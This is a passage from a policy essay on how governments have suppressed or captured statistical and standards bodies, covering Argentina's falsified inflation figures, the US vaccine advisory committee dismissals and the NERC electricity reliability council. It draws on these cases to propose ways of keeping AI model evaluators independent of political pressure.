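The government dismissed private estimates because their samples were small and unrepresentative. This was a fair criticism of some, but Cavallo tracked thousands of products, including 781 kinds of milk. He also found large gaps between his figures and the official ones when he used a second supermarket with richer customers, and when he counted only goods under price controls. When he copied the government's own basket of basic foods, its price rose 91% in his online data and 31% in the official figures. His index left out rents and most services,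 and the goods he tracked made up a little under half of the official index. But he compared it with the official figures for the same categories, so the omissions can't explain the gap.

The official rate was usually between a third and a half of the online one, and the two rose and fell together. Cavallo infers that someone was probably scaling down the final number, which only a few people handled, rather than altering thousands of individual prices. A reader who knew this could roughly correct the official rate by multiplying it by three. But the pattern didn't always hold. When a farmers' strike caused food shortages in March 2008, the online cost of the basic food basket jumped and the official cost barely moved.

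The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC used the price of basic goods to decide who counted as poor, and reported a poverty rate of 9.9%. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated 25.9%. He also estimated that the economy had grown by 0.5% in the year to March 2011, compared with an official figure of about 10%, though his growth estimate is rougher because it applies supermarket prices to the whole economy. Someone who had stopped believing the inflation figures would still not have known how many people were poor.

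### Fines, a censure and a slow repair

Argentina's private forecasters were an obvious substitute for official figures, but in February 2011 the government sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Most complied, according to Cavallo. Provincial governments had also published higher figures, but they depended on the federal government for tax money, and seven of them announced that they would stop.

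Cavallo's project was much harder to stop because his software could read the shops' websites from another country. The government raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits his inflation estimates far better than its own.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply it with accurate data, responded slowly. It welcomed Argentina's promise to improve its figures in July 2011 (IMF (2011)) and complained of insufficient progress in September 2012 (IMF (2012)). On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure (IMF (2013)), its first against any member, as Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reported. That December it set a timetable for fixing the data, starting with a new national price index by the end of March 2014 and running to February 2015, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic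 data extended by IMF*.

The manipulation nonetheless continued until a new government took office in December 2015. INDEC's new leaders suspended the price index while they rebuilt it, then resumed publication in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November. The censure probably gave the old government more reason to stop publishing false figures, but it took an election to put new people in charge. Cavallo's group published its own index for Argentina until February 2018, according to its website, Inflacion Verdadera.

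It is unclear why the government kept this up for so long. A lower index reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds, but Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials meant to hide a brief rise in inflation and then found it harder each year to admit it.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The American case involves both replacement and silence. Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. The CDC's director can accept or reject its advice. The advice matters because, according to the government's lawyers, insurers and the government's Medicaid programme must cover the vaccines the committee recommends (Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*).

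On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. He said in a department statement (HHS (2025)) that a "clean sweep" was necessary to restore public trust, and that the committee would no longer be a rubber stamp for industry. The department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, including 13 in 2024, and that without the removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

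Conflicts of interest would have been a reason that outsiders could check, but Kennedy's statement gave no details of any among the sitting members, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. He also wrote that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine, according to *RFK Jr. Removes All Members of CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee*. But it withdrew its recommendation for a rotavirus vaccine in 1999 and advised against a nasal flu vaccine in 2016. A high approval rate would be weak evidence anyway, because the committee mostly considers vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already found safe and effective. His point about appointments was true and openly political.

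New administrations have replaced scientific advisers before. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of two advisory panels in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument, since Kennedy appointed him to ACIP, but the precedent makes it hard to treat the ACIP dismissals alone as capture.

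What the new committee and the department did next is more informative:

| Date | Change | Did the committee vote? | Blocked by the court in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy orders the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | No | No |
| June 2025 | Against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccination becomes an individual decision instead of routine | Yes | Yes |
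| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination becomes an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | Yes, 8 to 3 | Yes |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations fall from 17 to 11 | No | Yes |

The largest change, in January, bypassed even the committee Kennedy had chosen. The CDC's acting director made it on the recommendation of the heads of three other health agencies, after talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. An elected government may prefer Denmark's approach, and the CDC's director may overrule the committee. But if Kennedy had openly overruled the old committee, parents could have compared its advice with his decision. Replacing its members let him announce new advice under the old committee's name. That comes close to capture if he chose the new members for the answers they would give. The medical societies that sued him say he did, but nobody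 has proved it, and three of the new members voted against the hepatitis B change.

### A committee that can't meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January schedule, the votes and 13 of the committee's 15 appointments. In his order, which Woodward and Zorn attached to their filing, he found that the department had not explained why it bypassed the committee. He also found that, even on a generous reading, only six members had meaningful experience with vaccines, though the committee's charter requires such expertise. These were preliminary findings about who was likely to win the case.

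The government appealed only the part about the appointments, so the old schedule stays in force however the appeals court rules. Its lawyers argue that a judge should not check each adviser's credentials, and that Murphy should have blocked only as many appointees as needed to restore balance. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge also complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

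The order left the committee without enough members to meet, and it has not met since December 2025. Kennedy could have named a new committee. Siri, a lawyer who supported the removals, complains in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the department never did so and never asked for the order to be suspended during the appeal. The government replies that any new members would also be challenged in court. On 30 October the CDC published a call for nominations. Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, reports three cancelled meetings and gives the next date as 24 to 26 February 2027.

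Some of the work has meanwhile moved to a task force in Kennedy's department. In August Trump gave it 90 days to propose changes to childhood vaccines. It missed the 8 November deadline, according to *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* in The Defender, a publication of Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines.

The committee's silence now resembles a total ban on reports. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved mFLUSIVA, Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. The committee has not recommended it. In an ordinary year, doctors might have taken that as a sign that the experts had doubts, but this year they can't infer anything from it because the committee couldn't have recommended any new vaccine, however good.

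### Advice without legal force

Medical societies could replace the committee's advice because they already had specialists, some of whom had served in the committee's working groups, and could read the published studies. The AAP released its own schedule in August 2025. Kennedy responded the same day that the 1986 law on vaccine injuries would not shield doctors from liability if they departed from the CDC's list. Murphy later cited this warning as evidence that the CDC's schedule had legal consequences, which is part of why he could review it.

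The societies couldn't make anyone pay for the vaccines they recommended. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Medicare covers mFLUSIVA because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law, but that private insurers don't have to cover it and some patients have paid for it themselves. The insurers' trade group has promised free coverage until the end of 2027, but only for vaccines that the committee has recommended. Eight states required wider coverage as of December 2025, but their laws don't apply to employers that insure their own staff, whose plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through a job.

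The Defender's *AAP-Led Coalition Calls on Congress to Fund Public Campaigns* reports that nine medical and vaccine groups have since asked Congress and others to ensure free access to the vaccines that major medical societies recommend. It stresses that all nine have taken money from vaccine makers. Kennedy made a similar charge against the old committee, so parents who believed him have little reason to trust these groups either. Parents who trust the societies have good advice, but they no longer follow the same vaccine schedule as everyone else.

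It would be difficult to measure how much the changes at the committee contributed to any fall in trust or vaccination. Both were already declining before June 2025, and the January schedule was in force for only ten weeks. The CDC has also lost more than a quarter of its workforce since 2024, as Romanik points out in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics*, and that loss could affect vaccination even if the committee were working normally.

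Cavallo's index had a similar weakness. It gave the public a credible inflation rate, but bonds linked to the official index still paid according to it. He also relied on INDEC for the weights in his index and for the income survey behind his poverty estimate. If the government had falsified those too, or stopped collecting them, he could not easily have replaced them with data from a supermarket's website.

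Once a model is on sale, a private AI evaluator can do something like what Cavallo did, because anyone can buy access and run a test. It can therefore replace a silenced institute fairly well for models already in use. It works much less well for warnings that have to come before release, because the evaluator still depends on the developer for access at that stage.

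## Which safeguards have protected standards bodies from governments?

Standards bodies have resisted governments best when someone the government couldn't dismiss, such as a legislature or a foreign delegation, had the final say. Fixed terms of office have protected them poorly, and compulsory fees have protected them mainly from industry.

### Statutes and terms of office

A founding statute mostly protects a body's existence. The AI institute at NIST has no such statute, so officials could change its name and tasks on their own. The PCAOB has one, so only Congress can abolish it, and an attempt to do so in 2025 failed. But the statute let the SEC replace most of the board's members and cut its budget within a year.

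A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can end it early. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts American jobs, has a four-year term by law, but the law doesn't limit the president's power to cut it short. On 1 August 2025, the BLS lowered its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000. Within hours, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

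Tougher legal wording may not help either. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can probably do little more to protect any official who holds executive power.

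A private body can protect its members by contract. According to Kalkar and colleagues, no one can end the contract of a member of Meta's Oversight Board without the consent of a separate group of trustees, who also serve fixed terms. A government that wanted a member removed would have to persuade the trustees.

### Publication dates set in advance

The BLS kept publishing its jobs figures after its commissioner was fired. The next report came out on schedule on 5 September and was worse for the government than the one before, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August and a loss of jobs in June. The career staff who calculated the figures were still there, and because the BLS announces its publication dates long in advance, everyone would have noticed a missing report.

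A schedule makes silence conspicuous, but it doesn't stop officials from publishing something false, as Argentina's did.

The AI institute has no such schedule. A law could require it to list every model within 30 days of testing, and to publish either a verdict or a reason for withholding one. Under such a law, officials could still have told it to stop publishing in June 2026, but someone would have had to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

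### Fees that companies can't refuse

Compulsory fees protected the accounting boards from companies but not from the SEC or Congress. A newer body's fees have also been challenged in court. In 2020 Congress empowered a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. It charges the industry fees, which at first depended on prize money. Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after getting a bill for roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The Authority now charges for each horse that starts a race.

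AI developers could fight a compulsory evaluation fee in the same way, and they have more money for lawyers than most racetracks do. Legislators can also keep some control. Drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992, a model Kalkar and colleagues recommend, but Congress has to renew those fees every five years.

### Separate testers with the same bad standard

Separating the testing of models from the licensing of testers removes a conflict of interest, but it protects the testers' judgement only on questions that the standard leaves to them. A similar separation didn't help with Dual_EC, the NSA's suspect random number generator. Private laboratories tested whether cryptographic products followed NIST's standard, and NIST issued the certificates. NIST would certify products using Dual_EC only if they used the NSA's elliptic-curve points, so an honest laboratory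 could apply the standard correctly and still approve a product with a back door.

### Colleagues abroad, and a move to Switzerland

American officials couldn't remove the foreign delegates who rejected the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck. The same safeguard could work for AI if institutes in several countries tested the same model and published separately, because one government could silence only its own institute. But most leading models are American, so the United States could cut off all foreign testers' access at once, as the directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026 threatened to do.

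A standards body can also move to another country. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a computer chip carries out. The foundation that maintains it was a Delaware corporation. In 2019, six months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the foundation announced that it would move to Switzerland, and it completed the move in March 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that people around the world would be more comfortable if it weren't incorporated in the United States. The move was a precaution, since no American restriction had stopped the foundation's work.

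RISC-V's move to Switzerland probably reassured its Chinese and European members, but it gave them less legal protection than they might think. American companies and engineers must obey American export rules wherever the association is registered. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the government to restrict Americans' work with China on RISC-V, and in 2024 the Commerce Department said it was studying the risks. Publishing its specifications, as the IETF does, protects RISC-V better. An AI evaluator that moved to Zurich would still need access to American models, and it would answer to Swiss officials instead of American ones.

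### How a voluntary electricity council became an enforcer

The best-documented example of a voluntary body gaining the force of law while keeping some independence is in electricity. American utilities set up a reliability council in 1968, three years after a blackout that hit about 30 million people. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote rules for operating the grid but couldn't punish anyone for breaking them.

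On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators didn't realise what was happening. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint investigation by the two countries found that companies had violated several of the North American Electric Reliability Council's voluntary rules, and its main recommendation was to make the rules binding.

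Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The next year, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write and enforce them. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, and a serious violation can now bring a fine of more than $1 million a day.

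This was absorption, because the state took over the function, but Congress limited it. NERC is still a private non-profit, and its members elect its trustees, who must be independent of the industry. A standard goes through four steps:

1. A team made up mostly of industry experts writes a draft, and anyone may comment.
2. Registered voters approve or reject it.
3. NERC's trustees adopt it.
4. FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

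FERC may also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself.

The voters belong to ten segments, such as owners of transmission lines, generating companies, large customers, small customers and government bodies. NERC calculates support for a draft as

support = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ / (yᵢ + nᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ and nᵢ are the yes and no votes in segment i. The weight wᵢ is 1 if at least ten members of the segment vote, and otherwise 0.1 for each voter. A draft needs two-thirds support to pass. Equal weights prevent 200 utilities from outvoting a dozen state officials, but a consumer segment with three voters has a weight of only 0.3. If all ten segments have full weight, any four that unanimously oppose a draft can block it, because support can't exceed 60%. At least six of the segments represent businesses that make, move or sell electricity.

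### The order after the Metcalf shooting

In April 2013 unknown attackers shot at the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. NERC had no binding standard on physical attacks, and on 7 March 2014 FERC ordered it to submit one within 90 days. The order required grid owners to identify their critical sites, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan, but left the details to NERC. NERC submitted the standard, CIP-014, in 77 days.

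FERC had also proposed letting government agencies add sites to an owner's list of critical ones, but it dropped that idea when it approved the standard in November 2014. The standard covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought owners could use that word to leave sites out. It told NERC to delete the word or deal with the problem another way, and NERC deleted it. FERC had obeyed the rule against writing standards, though an order about a single word comes close to editing the standard.

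The ban still matters because an agency that dislikes a technical conclusion has to give its reasons publicly and send the standard back to people who don't work for it. If the White House wanted a weaker standard, it would need FERC's cooperation, a draft from NERC's experts and the votes of an industry that might object. Officials could still apply pressure privately, but they would have to win over far more people than at the AI institute.

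### Slow where the industry was reluctant

The same procedure was very slow to produce binding rules on cold weather. In February 2011, power plants froze in Texas, causing rolling blackouts. Investigators from FERC and NERC found that many plants had prepared badly for winter, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021, a much worse freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first binding rules on winter preparation that August, and they took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the earlier blackouts. FERC shares the blame with the industry, since it could have ordered a standard in 2011.

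FERC had already noticed that voters could block a standard it had ordered. In 2010 it told NERC to change its rules, and NERC's trustees can now, as a last resort, send FERC such a standard without the voters' approval. The trustees first used this power in August 2024, after voters had rejected a draft on how solar farms, wind farms and batteries should behave when the grid is disturbed. The voters passed a revised draft that autumn. The rule change weakened the industry's veto and increased FERC's influence.

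In 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary a separate power to issue temporary orders to protect the grid if the president declares an emergency. A law on AI testing could likewise give an official a temporary emergency power, so that nobody has to weaken the ordinary procedure to speed it up.

It is hard to tell whether binding standards made the grid more reliable. North America hasn't had a blackout as large as the 2003 one since then, but such blackouts are rare. Two hit at least 30 million people in the 39 years from 1965 to 2003. At that rate, the chance of going 23 years without another is e^(−23 × 2/39), or about 31%, even if the standards did nothing. Utilities also installed better sensors in the meantime. The tree-trimming rules have probably helped, because they address a known cause of the 2003 blackout, but the Texas freeze caused failures that no binding rule covered.

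Some evidence suggests that NERC can still publish findings a government dislikes. Its statute requires it to assess the grid's reliability periodically. In November 2014 it warned that the Obama administration's proposed limits on carbon emissions from power plants might not leave enough time to keep the grid reliable. In the final rule, the limits began two years later than in the proposal. But many utilities also wanted more time, so NERC's warning is better evidence of independence from the government than from the industry.

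### How much independence the courts allow

Congress couldn't have given NERC binding power without government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for every mine. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could bind their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether the private body is subordinate to an agency.

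Courts have considered how much supervision that requires in the horse-racing cases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's rule-making power in 2022 because the FTC couldn't properly control it. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have accepted it. An agency with this power can rewrite a private body's standards, which FERC can't do to NERC's.

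The courts still disagree about whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate trainers, search their premises and fine them before the FTC gets involved. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that the Sixth Circuit upheld this arrangement in December 2025 because the Authority "lacks the final say". On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the opposite, reasoning that reviewing a penalty afterwards does nothing to supervise the search or subpoena that came first. FBT Gibbons notes that the court contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce the rules of the brokers' private regulator itself, cancel that regulator's registration and remove its directors. The court therefore treated some of the strongest means of controlling a private body as support for the legality of its enforcement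 powers.

The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so the Authority has kept operating in most of the country. Oklahoma and its allies had already petitioned the Supreme Court in May to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's response filed on 28 August, describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, which makes it sound as subordinate as possible.

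NERC looks safer than the Authority under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, because FERC can enforce the standards itself and a NERC penalty can't take effect until at least 31 days after NERC reports it to FERC, which can change it. But another argument would threaten both bodies. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Authority's directors are federal officers because they make binding rules, so the president, a department head or a court must appoint them. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim. If the Supreme Court accepted it, a private body with binding powers could no longer choose its own leaders, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably remove them.

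An AI evaluator that only publishes its opinions can operate without an agency having the power to overrule it. If the evaluator can compel a developer to hand over a model or block a model's release, an agency must have that power. These legal powers therefore make the evaluator somewhat less independent, though Congress can set the procedure the agency must follow to overrule it.

### Four proposals for AI

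| Proposal | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Accountability it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees run by a separate administrator | Cutting off an evaluator's grant or annual budget, and developers choosing lenient evaluators | Control of the fee, and withholding assignments | Legislators' yearly vote on the money |
| A designating body outside government | Dismissals, hiring freezes and orders to staff | Withdrawing recognition, and pressure on developers | Voters' power to replace those who decide |
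| A statute for the US testing centre | Closing it, moving its work or changing its job by order | Firing its director, cutting its budget and informal pressure | A new government's freedom to change its priorities quickly |
| Publishing who can remove and who pays each member | Hidden dependence | Every open use of power | Almost none |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that companies would pay into in advance. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would assign evaluators under published rules, and the fund would pay for completed work whatever the result. It would reserve part of the money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Those tests could be very useful if officials had pressured the first evaluator.

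But a publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees every year, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, so it could restrict funding for the whole system at once. Removing that approval might be illegal. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy fund with a private administrator because the government agency stayed in control. A safer design would have Congress write the fee formula into law and let the agency reject a budget only for published reasons.

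Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to put the body that designates evaluators outside government, to shield it from political shifts and salary caps. This works well while evaluation is voluntary. If the law required developers to use a designated evaluator, the private body could shut a firm out of the market, and courts would probably insist that an agency have the power to review its decisions. The plan's arbitration authority, which would settle disputes over access to models with "final and legally binding authority", looks more legally vulnerable. If it were private and developers had to submit to it, its decisions couldn't be final under the horse-racing cases. A private designating body could also fall under the industry's influence, and freedom of information laws generally wouldn't cover it.

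A statute for the testing centre at NIST would do the most to address what has already happened there, though a president could still leave the director's post vacant. The statute could define the centre's job and require the list of tested models and the publication deadlines described above. It could also require staff to record any contact from the White House about an unfinished evaluation. Agencies that decide formal disputes already have to put outside contacts about pending cases on the public record.

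The easiest proposal to carry out is for each body to publish who appoints, pays and can remove every member. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar disclosure for AI developers, who would name the person able to stop a release and say whether anyone had ever used or tested that power. They want an answer to include a name, a date and a number, because a process is too easy to describe. A standards body could publish how often an official asked it to change or delay a finding in the past year, and how often it agreed.

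Publication wouldn't stop an official from firing people, and a list of who pays each member would show a hostile government where to apply pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the names of people who challenge a decision out of the public record, so that junior staff can object safely. A standards body could publish the rest without waiting for a law or for other bodies to do the same.
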